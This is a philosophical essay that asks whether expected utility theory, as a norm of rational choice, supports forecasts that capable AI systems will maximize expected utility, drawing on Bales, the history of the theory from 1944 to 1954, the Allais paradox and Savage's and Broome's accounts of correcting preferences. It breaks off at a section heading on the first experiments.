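# Expected utility as a norm and as a forecast about capable AI systems

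## Expected utility and the step from "ought" to "will"

Expected utility theory describes how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Some writers on artificial intelligence also use it to predict how sufficiently capable machines will choose.

People who want to prepare for AI systems well beyond today's know little about how those systems will behave, so it would help to know the general form of the systems' choices, whatever their design. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument that expected utility theory describes that form, in order to criticise it. He concludes that the simple version of the argument fails, though weaker versions may survive.

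### From money to utility

Suppose someone offers a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. The bet is a gamble, an option with different possible outcomes and a stated probability for each. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives an expected monetary value of £3 (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4), so an agent who cared only about expected money would accept.

Money is a poor measure of what outcomes are worth. Thoma's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with an old puzzle, the St Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with each tails before the first heads. The expected payout is 2 × ½ + 4 × ¼ + 8 × ⅛ and so on, which is infinite, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli's explanation, in 1738, was that extra money matters less to people the more they already have. The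 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats his example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper would be foolish to.

According to Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, Bernoulli defended the logarithm as a plausible idealisation of how extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. Using the logarithm reverses the ranking in the coin bet for someone poor enough. A person who owns £100 should take the bet, because the average of log 110 and log 96, about 4.632, is higher than log 100, about 4.605. A person who owns £5 should refuse, because the average of log 15 and log 1, about 1.354, is lower than log 5, about 1.609.

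The general rule replaces money with utility, a number that measures how desirable the agent finds an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

The probabilities may be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief.

Utilities must represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She would most like to be dry with her hands free, then dry and carrying the umbrella, then wet. If those outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. She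 ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, but she should take the umbrella in the first and leave it in the second.

### The axioms and the representation theorem

Nobody can observe an agent's utilities directly, so decision theorists start from preferences and ask what conditions they must meet for suitable utilities to exist. In the usual notation, A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ≽ B means that it prefers A or is indifferent, and pA + (1−p)C is the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The conditions are the following four axioms.

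- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. An investor looking at two similar portfolios meets it easily, since she prefers one of them or does not mind which she gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a harder comparison, between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone who has no preference here, and is not indifferent either, violates the axiom.
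- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A buyer who prefers the hatchback to the saloon and the saloon to the van should prefer the hatchback to the van. She may not, if she compares hatchback and saloon on speed, saloon and van on safety, and hatchback and van on looks.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. A good enough chance of the best outcome beats the middle one for certain, and a poor enough chance does not. Many people think they would accept no risk of death at all for the sake of $10. The same people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* observes, would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.
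- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water. The chance of water is the same in both gambles and gives no reason to switch.

Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent, in the sense of the word that matters for this debate.

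A representation theorem shows that any agent with such preferences can be described as maximizing expected utility for some utility function. The best-known one goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. Given the axioms, there is some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam that she likes exactly as much as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble has a ¾ chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets a utility of ¾. By independence, we can then replace Bangkok with this gamble wherever it appears as a prize. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam becomes a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 0.375. Every gamble over the three cities reduces in this way to a chance of Cardiff equal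 to its expected utility. The traveller prefers a higher chance of Cardiff, so she prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, still three quarters of the way up the scale, and the traveller would make the same choices.

The converse also holds, so preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if a utility function of this kind exists. The theorem doesn't establish which people, firms or machines have such preferences, and it would still be true if every agent violated independence. Showing that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms takes separate arguments about what rationality requires.

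### Computing expected utility and fitting the formula

Even an agent that satisfies the axioms may not calculate expected utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but that this does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires while keeping his own preferences. Holmes's choices still fit the utilities and probabilities that the theorem assigned to him before the blow, but those numbers no longer describe what he believes or wants.

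Calling an AI system an expected utility maximizer can mean two things. The system might contain something like a utility function and a set of probabilities, calculate the expected utility of each option and choose the highest. Or it might be an as-if maximizer, an agent whose choices fit expected utility maximization whatever happens inside it. Bales works with the as-if claim, arguing that which of the two is true makes no difference for prediction. That seems right if we already know that the system's choices will continue to fit the formula. But if we have seen only its past choices, we will probably have to look at what produces them to find a reason to expect future choices to fit.

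The as-if claim is weaker than the claim about inner workings, but it is still demanding. Calculating expected utilities is computationally intractable if an agent represents the world in enough detail. Bales reports that some researchers argue as-if maximization is intractable too, because an agent whose choices always matched the results of the calculation would somehow have found those results. Bales does not find this argument decisive, because a coarser representation makes the calculation feasible, and a tractable procedure might come close enough to maximization for the theory to model it well. In either case, the forecast becomes one about approximate maximizers.

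Thoma notes that expected utility could be a good standard for judging people's choices but a bad method for making them, if most people are poor at the calculation and do better with simple rules of thumb.

### Three claims that share a formula

Writers do not always distinguish three claims about expected utility. The descriptive claim is that people do maximize it. The normative claim is that rational agents ought to maximize it. The claim about AI is a forecast that sufficiently capable systems will maximize it.

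If people reliably make choices that don't maximize expected utility, then expected utility theory is wrong as a description of how they choose. That alone doesn't refute it as a norm, just as widespread lying doesn't refute a duty to be honest. The forecast that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility is like the description, since it would be wrong if those systems chose otherwise.

People understandably confuse the normative claim with the predictive one, because expected utility theory developed largely in economics. In that field, as *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* remarks, many generalizations about how people choose also serve as claims about how they ought to choose.

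Expected utility still has wide support as a norm, but researchers no longer generally regard it as an adequate description of people's choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). Even if the norm is correct, this counts against the forecast, because people are intelligent and still violate the norm. Bales reports that many nonhuman animals at least come close to satisfying the axioms, which he takes as a suggestive but far from decisive reason to doubt that more intelligence means fewer violations. AI systems may be different, but some fact about AI systems would have to explain the difference.

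### The inference and its missing premise

Written out in its barest form, the inference goes like this.

1. An agent ought to have preferences that satisfy the axioms.
2. Any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms is an as-if maximizer.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable AI systems will be as-if maximizers.

The conclusion does not follow. If every capable AI system preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, Premise 1 could still be true, and the systems would have preferences that they ought not to have. Premise 2 would be unaffected, since it concerns only agents that satisfy the axioms, but the conclusion would be false.

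The argument needs a linking premise to get from the norm to the forecast. The most direct one would be that sufficiently capable AI systems will have the preferences they ought to have, at least as far as the axioms go. Adding this premise makes the argument valid, and nearly all the doubt about the conclusion is then doubt about the premise.

A writer can easily assume the premise without noticing by starting with one meaning of "rational" and ending with another. In decision theory, a rational agent chooses as it ought to, but in ordinary talk about machines, a rational system is one that is good at working things out and getting things done. Calling a system "capable" doesn't establish the premise either. Bales counts an AI system as an artificial general intelligence if it is at least roughly comparable to humans across a range of cognitive tasks. Humans meet that standard but violate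 the axioms, so meeting it doesn't require satisfying them.

Bales reconstructs the argument differently. He credits its outline to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and its development to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and he states it with three premises. Exploitability is the premise that anyone who violates an axiom is open to a series of trades ending in a guaranteed loss. Avoidance is the premise that artificial general intelligences will not be open to such trades. If both hold, these systems satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem they are as-if maximizers. Informativeness is the premise that knowing this would help predict what they will do. Bales adds it because an abstract model of these systems would otherwise have little point, but he finds immediate grounds to reject it, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

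This version reaches the forecast without using an "ought", and Avoidance replaces the linking premise. Bales cautions that the existing philosophical literature on these trades is mostly about whether being open to them shows that an agent is irrational, and that its results might rest on assumptions that are true of ideally rational agents but false of AI systems.

One ought to add correctly, and most people would bet heavily that a pocket calculator will. Their confidence comes mostly from what they know about calculators: engineers designed the circuits to add, the manufacturer tested them, and customers would have returned a model that got sums wrong. If a damaged calculator shows 13 for 7 + 5, the forecast about that calculator is false, but the rules of arithmetic still hold. Knowing how a calculator is built also helps predict its errors. Many cheap eight-digit models show 0.9999999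 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3 because they drop the digits they have no room for, while someone who knew only the right answer would have predicted 1.

For AI systems, the corresponding facts would have to explain why violations of the axioms disappear as capability grows. There are four main candidates.

- Reflection: a capable agent will notice that its preferences violate an axiom, see this as a mistake and correct it.
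- Cost: violations lose an agent things it values, for instance through a money pump (a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss), and a capable agent will not go on paying.
- Self-modification: an AI system that can rewrite its own code will remove the violations that get in the way of its goals.
- Selection and training: developers keep and improve the systems that perform best, and this will weed out violations in so far as they hurt performance.

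People made the argument from reflection long before anyone applied it to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Chris Starmer finds a version of it in a 1952 paper by Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. In this version, genuine principles of rationality would be evident to most people, who would then act on them. Starmer disputes the argument. Bales is unsure that AI systems would modify themselves as the argument requires, and bases the case for Avoidance on selection and on the amount of work that people and AI systems will put into making AI competent.

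Of the four, only reflection relies on the norm. If violations disadvantage systems enough, or if training removes them, capable systems could come to behave as if they maximized expected utility even if every argument that they ought to is unsound. A sound argument for the norm will make no difference to what systems do if violations do little to disadvantage them and training leaves those violations in place, unless the systems accept the norm and act on it.

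## How expected utility came to be defended as a norm, 1944 to 1954

According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, few economists still supported expected utility by the early 1940s. Within about ten years, some of the most prominent economists were defending it as a standard of rational choice. Its defenders kept the same formula but changed their minds about what could count as evidence against it.

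### From measuring utility to explaining gamblers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted utilities for their theory of games, in which a player may do best to pick a move at random and so faces a gamble. They published their axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added a mathematical appendix on them to the 1947 edition. The axioms are conditions for measuring utility, and Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not mean them as rules for people to obey. Measuring length likewise requires that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third.

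Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, observes that the 1947 appendix does not include the independence axiom, although most later versions of the theorem do. Małecka credits the economists Paul Samuelson and Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash with each proposing it independently. Much of the later argument about the theory as a norm was about this axiom.

In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, both at the University of Chicago, used the theory to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose a man pays £150 to insure against a 1% chance of losing £10,000, an expected loss of £100. He also pays £2 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning £1 million, an expected prize of £1. He pays more than the expected loss to avoid one risk, and more than the expected prize to take another. If each extra pound added less to his utility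 than the one before, as Bernoulli supposed, he might buy the insurance but would never buy the ticket. Friedman and Savage therefore proposed that extra pounds add less and less utility up to some level of wealth, and then more and more.

They were describing people. They inferred the shape of the curve from what people buy, and other purchases could have shown that they were wrong. Samuelson, who taught at MIT, thought little of the explanation. *Samuelson & Expected Utility*, a short 2017 account of the episode, quotes his reply that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal". Dostoyevsky was a novelist who gambled compulsively, and Pascal was one of the mathematicians who founded probability theory. Samuelson presumably meant that gamblers have motives that a curve for the utility of money leaves out.

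### Marschak and the appeal to logic

Marschak defended expected utility on grounds that did not depend on how anyone gambles. Zappia (2022) quotes him in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*. In 1950 Marschak argued that an advisable decision has to obey logic and arithmetic, but that these do not settle which decisions are advisable. He wrote that we need further postulates to "prolong" logic and arithmetic into the realm of decision. A year later he described the search for norms of reasonable behaviour as "a problem in logic, not in psychology".

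Marschak wanted the expected utility axioms to have the same standing as the rules of logic, which logicians would have no reason to revise if a survey found that many people hold contradictory beliefs. But in a 1947 letter to the social theorist Karl Polanyi, he agreed that equating "economic" with "rational" would make realistic economics almost impossible.

The comparison with logic is least obvious for the independence axiom. The usual argument for it is that a person receives only one of the prizes in a gamble. Bread is worth more to most people with butter than without, so a shopper has to consider the two together. But if a coin toss decides whether she gets bread or butter, she will never have both. The prize for tails can't make the prize for heads better or worse, so it gives her no reason to change which prize she prefers for heads.

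Between mid-April and early May 1950, Samuelson wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom system for expected utility, but by 1952 he was a resolute supporter of the theory. Moscati (2016), in *How economists came to accept expected utility theory*, uses the letters that Samuelson, Savage, Friedman and Marschak exchanged between May and September 1950 to reconstruct what happened in between. Małecka reports that Samuelson had been a fierce critic of the theory as a description, and that the normative appeal of the independence axiom convinced him. The letters also changed Savage's position. He had supported the theory for its simplicity, its fit with the evidence and its plausibility as a norm, but afterwards he relied mainly on its plausibility as a norm.

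None of these accounts attributes the change to new findings about gamblers. Samuelson could continue to believe that Dostoyevsky understood roulette players better than Pascal did while holding that a rational player would satisfy the independence axiom.

Marschak had been director of the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics, a group of mathematical economists in Chicago. Herfeld (2018), in *From Theories of Human Behavior to Rules of Rational Choice*, finds a similar change across the whole group between the mid-1940s and the early 1950s, which she calls a normative turn. Economists there at first had high hopes that theories of rational choice would give them testable hypotheses about economic regularities. As the research programme of the next director, Tjalling Koopmans, replaced Marschak's, they increasingly treated these theories as recommendations to individuals, organisations,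 governments and teams. Marschak's own statements of 1950 and 1951 suggest that the two programmes overlapped. Herfeld (2017), in *Between mathematical formalism, normative choice rules, and the behavioural sciences*, says mathematical economists preferred axioms to behavioural theories partly because axioms improved the foundations of economics and so raised its standing as a science.

### Savage's book of 1954

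In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the gambles come with stated probabilities, as in roulette. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* extends the theory to choices without stated probabilities. The agent chooses among acts, and each act has a consequence in each possible state of the world.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences when an event does not happen, the agent's preference between them should depend only on their consequences when it does. Suppose a farmer is choosing between wheat and barley, and her insurer will pay her the same sum for either crop if the river floods. Her choice should then depend only on how the crops would do without a flood. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy this principle and several other axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities and a utility function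 with which the agent can be described as maximizing expected utility.

Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, argues that Savage's real aim was to reform statistics. During the war a US Navy captain had complained that statisticians wanted thousands of rounds to compare two ways of firing shells, when a seasoned officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald responded with a test in which the experimenter decides after every observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or continue observing. Wald treated statistical problems as choices about what to do, and Savage wanted to give such choices a foundation in axioms. The experimenter needs a rule for making these choices. The rule doesn't have to describe how statisticians already choose, and it would be of little use as advice if they all followed it already.

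According to Giocoli, Savage's book failed to put traditional statistical methods on a new footing, as Savage himself acknowledged, but it was a great success in economics. Economists built its rational agent into their models of markets and games, again using the theory as a description, although Savage had defended it as a norm. The older uses had never really stopped. According to *Axiomatic Choice Theory Traveling between Mathematical Formalism, Normative Choice Rules*, researchers between 1944 and 1956 used the axioms to prescribe behaviour, to state hypotheses about it and to measure what individuals value, and newer versions of the theory did not fully replace older ones.

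### Whether the norm came after the contrary evidence

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais presented a pair of choices in which many people, including Savage, violated expected utility theory. Savage then revised his answer and kept his axioms. Historians disagree about whether economists began treating the theory as a norm in order to protect it from evidence like this.

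Małecka reports Wade Hands's suggestion that the normative reading may have been a "defensive methodological move". Experiments were showing that expected utility poorly described how people choose, and its supporters could keep it by treating it as a benchmark. She also cites Floris Heukelom, who links the success of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky among economists to their reinterpretation of the theory as a norm.

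Moscati and Mongin find both the normative and the descriptive reading well before the experiments. Moscati's history starts around 1650, with mathematicians who tried to work out what people of good sense should pay to enter a game of chance and checked their answers against how merchants and skilled players behaved. Mongin, who has studied the Paris conference in detail, concludes that the debate there was mainly about norms. Allais said his argument concerned the "rational man", not the "real man". Decision theorists generally came to treat the choices in his examples as an empirical refutation of expected utility only around the late 1970s.

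The dates support Moscati and Mongin's account of how the norm began. Marschak published his case in 1950 and 1951, and Samuelson had changed his mind before the Paris meeting. Mosteller and Nogee claimed that their experiment, published in 1951, supported expected utility, and according to Małecka, researchers did not begin testing choices like Allais's experimentally until the mid-1960s. Małecka lists both Herfeld and Hands as believers in a normative turn, but the turn Herfeld describes was over before most of the contrary experiments took place.

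Hands's suggestion is more plausible for the later period. Once the experimental results had accumulated, an economist who had accepted the theory both as a description and as a norm could drop the description and keep the norm, which already had its own supporting arguments.

### What "normative" could mean

Małecka finds that economists and philosophers mean several things when they call expected utility theory normative. Some treat the axioms as a definition of rationality, others as formal conditions on preferences, as an ideal, or as a standard for judging choices. These meanings have different implications for behaviour.

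If "rational" means having preferences that satisfy the axioms, then by the representation theorem every rational agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility. This cannot turn out to be false, but it predicts nothing about a particular agent until we know that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, which is what the forecast about AI was meant to predict.

If the axioms are formal conditions that preferences ought to satisfy, they apply to preferences taken together. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has to change at least one of these preferences to satisfy transitivity, but reversing any one of them would be enough. Depending on which one it reverses, it will rank A, B or C first. So even if we were certain that the agent would come to satisfy the axiom, we would not know what it would choose.

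An ideal can be a simplification, like the frictionless plane in physics, or a goal, like perfect honesty. Małecka points out that the idealizations in expected utility theory seem to serve as both. Calculations for a frictionless plane are accurate when there is little friction. Treated as a simplification, the theory will likewise predict an agent's choices well if the things that cause violations have little influence on that agent. Treated as a goal, it can be expected to predict those choices only if the agent pursues the goal and is able to get close to it.

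A standard for judging choices doesn't by itself predict them, just as an examiner can't tell from a mark scheme alone what pupils will write, because the scheme can be used to grade any answer, good or bad. She could make a prediction if she learned that their teacher had drilled them on the scheme, or that the school had expelled everyone who scored badly.

Using the theory as a benchmark can also distort research. Małecka draws here on the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski, who argue that social scientists tend to treat rational behaviour as natural and look for explanations only when people depart from it. Satisfying the axioms needs a cause as much as violating them does, but a forecaster can easily overlook this with AI by asking only what would make a highly capable system violate them, finding no answer, and concluding that it will satisfy them.

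### Małecka's argument and the replies to it

Małecka argues that none of these meanings makes expected utility theory a prescription for how people ought to behave. If the theory is a philosophical account of rationality, it describes what being rational consists in, and whether we ought to be rational is a separate question. If it is an ideal or a standard, its prescription applies only to people who want to be rational in this sense. She thinks this does not make the theory special, because a theory of altruistic behaviour would be normative in the same way for anyone who wanted to be altruistic. In her view, money-pump arguments show only that satisfying the axioms can have some value for an agent.

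She finds some support in Morgenstern. In 1972 he wrote that someone who wishes to behave optimally can learn from a theory how he ought to behave, provided that the theory is absolutely convincing. By this he partly meant that people accept the theory "for its predictive worth". Małecka replies that expected utility theory does not seem to meet this condition, given its experimental record. Morgenstern thus required a theory to predict well before it could be used as advice, whereas the inference about AI derives the prediction from the advice.

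The philosopher Francesco Guala defends the idea of a normative theory by arguing that such theories can fail tests of their own. On Allais's minimal notion of rationality, a rational person pursues mutually consistent ends and uses means appropriate to them. On Guala's reading, completeness and transitivity spell out part of this notion but independence does not. Decision theorists could therefore accept Mark Machina's 1982 generalized theory, which drops independence, as a theory of rational choice. Małecka objects that comparing a theory with a notion of rationality one already holds is not falsification, which by definition requires empirical data. She may be right about the word "falsification", but the theory's defenders need only the weaker point that people can criticise and revise a norm for good reasons.

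I think there is a better reply to her comparison with altruism.

A person may not want to be altruistic, but any agent with aims has a reason not to waste the means of achieving them. If violating the axioms wastes those means, the "ought" applies to every such agent. Małecka's argument leaves room for this reply because she sets aside the general question of whether rationality is normative. But the reply makes the prescription depend on what an agent loses by violating the axioms, and an agent that loses nothing would have no reason of this kind to stop.

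### What a forecaster has to add

According to Małecka, Allais complained that reinterpreting expected utility theory as a norm made it unscientific, because its supporters could dismiss any contrary choice as irrational. Marschak and Savage could accept a theory protected in this way, since they wanted rules for choosing well. A forecaster can't, because violations fail to refute the norm only if it makes no claim that agents will follow it.

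Besides giving a linking premise, the forecaster has to say what would show her to be wrong. Suppose she predicts that highly capable systems will satisfy independence, and then a system that writes good software and proves new theorems violates it. If she answers that the system can't have been highly capable, she has made satisfying the axioms part of what "capable" means, so her forecast is true by definition. To avoid this, she needs a measure of capability that doesn't refer to the axioms, such as success at a range of tasks, and she needs to say beforehand how rare violations should be at a given level of capability.

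She must also decide what counts as an outcome. Tversky remarked in 1975 that the axioms can serve as maxims of rational choice only under an intended interpretation, and that utility theory does not include the criteria for choosing one. For example, a guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but the medium slice when there is also a large one. If the outcomes are just slices, he seems to have reversed his preference between small and medium. If taking the largest slice on the plate is a different outcome from taking the same slice when a larger one is there, his choices are consistent. A forecaster who chooses between these descriptions only after seeing what the guest does can make almost any behaviour fit the axioms.

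Friedman and Savage argued in 1952 that people will recognise genuine principles of rationality and act on them. This would explain why people's choices might fit expected utility theory. If the argument is right, people who see that their choices violate the independence axiom should want to change them, which can be tested.

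## Whether people correct their violations when shown them, from 1952

During a lunch break at the Paris conference in May 1952, Allais asked Savage to make two hypothetical choices. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes the choices using the dollar prizes from Savage's 1954 account of the episode. The prizes would be about ten times as large in 2020 money.

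The first choice was between these two gambles:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice was between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000 and an 89% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 90% chance of nothing.

Savage picked Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, and later explained why many people would do the same. In the first choice, the chance of a very large fortune instead of a large one doesn't make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal, so the much larger prize looks better.

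No utility function fits both choices. With the prizes in millions of dollars:

1. Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5) + 0.01 u(0).
2. Subtracting 0.89 u(0.5) from both sides gives 0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0).
3. Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, after subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides, means 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5).

Line 3 contradicts line 2, and being cautious about money does not remove the contradiction. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $500,000 has a utility of 1, someone for whom $2,500,000 has a utility below 1.1 should choose Gambles 1 and 3, and someone for whom it has a utility above 1.1 should choose Gambles 2 and 4.

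### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage thought that someone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the cases where it seems to lead them astray, and decide on reflection whether to keep their first impression or accept what the theory implies. To do this, he imagined a 100-ticket lottery that would produce all four gambles.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
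| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Savage therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, where Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. In both choices, he was deciding whether to give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000.

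Savage found that he would keep the gift. He therefore still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but he now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that in reversing this second preference he had "corrected an error", though he admitted that his original choices still attracted him.

He regarded the preference for the gift as a matter of personal taste. A bolder person could follow the same steps, give up the gift, and choose Gambles 2 and 4. The reasoning leads to choices that fit the sure-thing principle, but it doesn't determine which pair a person chooses.

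### The norm as a prediction

Violating an axiom without noticing shows little about what someone would do on reflection. Savage changed his choice once he understood that it violated an axiom, as the argument from reflection predicts. If agents in general did the same, and if more capable agents were better at noticing violations, the argument would have the premise it needs to link the norm to the forecast.

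Kahneman and Tversky made a similar prediction in 1979, in the paper that introduced prospect theory, their alternative to expected utility as a description of choice. They wrote that decision makers normally correct inconsistent or intransitive preferences when they notice them, and that violations persist because people in many situations have no opportunity to discover them. They didn't say how the correction happens. Dietrich and colleagues suggest, in an earlier draft of their own paper, that the remark may have been a tactical concession by psychologists who were attacking economic theory and had little interest in norms at the time.

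In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa defined a way of behaving as rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. He recommends that decision theorists "go out and preach" the classical theory. If people then want to change their choices, the theory succeeds as a norm.

Gilboa's definition is compatible with either result. A person who listens to Savage's argument, understands it and keeps Gambles 1 and 4 is rational by this definition, despite violating expected utility theory. The definition alone therefore gives no reason to expect rational agents to satisfy the axioms, because whether they do depends on how well arguments like Savage's persuade them.

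Such a test also needs a measure of understanding that does not depend on agreement, just as the forecast about AI needs a measure of capability that does not refer to the axioms.

### Broome's doubt about reasoning one's way to rationality

A person may accept a requirement of rationality and still be unable to change her preferences to meet it. The philosopher John Broome argued in 2013 that many writers on rationality overlook this problem. They describe what rationality requires and assume that anyone who knows a requirement can reason her way to meeting it.

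Broome says that a person reasons by calling some of her attitudes to mind and forming a new one from them, following a rule that seems right to her. Believing in a requirement does not give her such a rule. A student may believe her lecturer that proof by contradiction is valid, yet find that no such step seems right when she tries it herself.

She might reason more directly that rationality requires her to prefer A to B, and so decide to prefer A to B. But people can't usually form a preference just by deciding to, as they can raise an arm. Broome allows that she might be able to if "preferring A" means only being in a state that would typically lead her to choose A. An as-if maximizer needs preferences only in this sense, so the obstacle matters less for the forecast than it does for Broome.

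Another difficulty is that some requirements forbid attitudes. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, for example, should not prefer C to A. In Broome's theory, reasoning can give her a preference for A over C, but it can't remove her preference for C over A, because reasoning only creates attitudes. It also can't start from a missing attitude. This is a problem for completeness, since a gap in her preferences gives her nothing to reason from. Dietrich and colleagues proved versions of these limits in a formal model in 2019.

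Broome thinks automatic psychological processes normally keep people's preferences consistent, but he says little about how they work. He also mentions ways someone could change her preferences without reasoning, such as going to a hypnotist or, in science fiction, taking a pill. A system that can edit its own preferences, like those in Omohundro's argument about self-improving machines, would have another way to do so.

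### How Savage changed his mind

Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct Savage's change of mind in four stages, to see whether it avoids Broome's objections.

1. Savage comes to the ticket table with the preferences he formed at lunch, including the one for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.
2. Looking at the table, he finds that he prefers Gamble 3 on the assumption that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up. On the assumption that one of the others comes up, he is indifferent, because both gambles then pay nothing. He also believes that tickets 1 to 11 have a real chance of winning.
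3. He puts these attitudes together: assuming tickets 1 to 11, rather Gamble 3; assuming the other tickets, either will do; it may be one of tickets 1 to 11; so, rather Gamble 3.
4. He now has two contradictory preferences, and the preference for Gamble 4 disappears.

Only the third stage is reasoning in Broome's sense, and it works. Savage thinks about tickets and prizes, using a rule that seems right to him, and his resulting preference for Gamble 3 happens to satisfy the sure-thing principle. He uses no premise about rationality, such as that rationality requires him to obey the principle.

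The fourth stage is automatic. Savage described a similar change in himself, one he had not reasoned his way to, in his reply to an imagined critic of transitivity. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable, and when he looked at the three preferences together he found that at least one "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

So people can come to satisfy an axiom partly by reasoning. But the reconstruction doesn't explain why Savage gave up his preference for Gamble 4 rather than his new preference for Gamble 3, which would have put him back where he started. Dietrich and colleagues think he kept the new preference because he approved of the ticket table as a way of looking at the choice. The table resembles the framework of acts and states in his own theory. Someone who has never studied decision theory might not share his approval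 of the table, and her preference for Gamble 4 might return as soon as she saw the bare probabilities again.

Savage illustrated his idea of an error with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling. Then the man reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage says the man's inclination to buy the radio was an error. But the man has judged the same sum differently in two settings, and Savage does not say what makes the second judgment right. Likewise, a reader given only the probabilities is likely to compare a 90% chance of getting nothing with an 89% chance, which seems a small difference, while a reader given the ticket table is likely to compare a 1% chance of getting nothing with no such chance, which seems a large one.

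The layout of the tickets matters too. Suppose that Gamble 3 still wins on tickets 1 to 11 but Gamble 4 wins on tickets 91 to 100. The probabilities and prizes are unchanged. Tickets 12 to 90 pay nothing under either gamble, so by Savage's method we can ignore them. Of the other 21, eleven pay $500,000 under Gamble 3 and ten pay $2,500,000 under Gamble 4. Many people who would have kept the gift would surely prefer Gamble 4 here. Savage's axioms imply that the layout is irrelevant, but someone still deciding whether to accept those axioms can't take that for granted.

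Dietrich and colleagues also looked for a lapse in Savage's original choice of Gamble 4 that almost anyone would call an error, but found none. He knew all the prizes and probabilities, he made no slip in reasoning because he had chosen intuitively, and nothing suggests a failure of self-control. At most, he had failed to think of the ticket table.

Savage had enough information and mathematical ability when he chose Gamble 4, so his case is a difficulty for a forecaster who expects violations to disappear as agents become better informed and better at calculating.

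### The first experiments, 1968 to 1979

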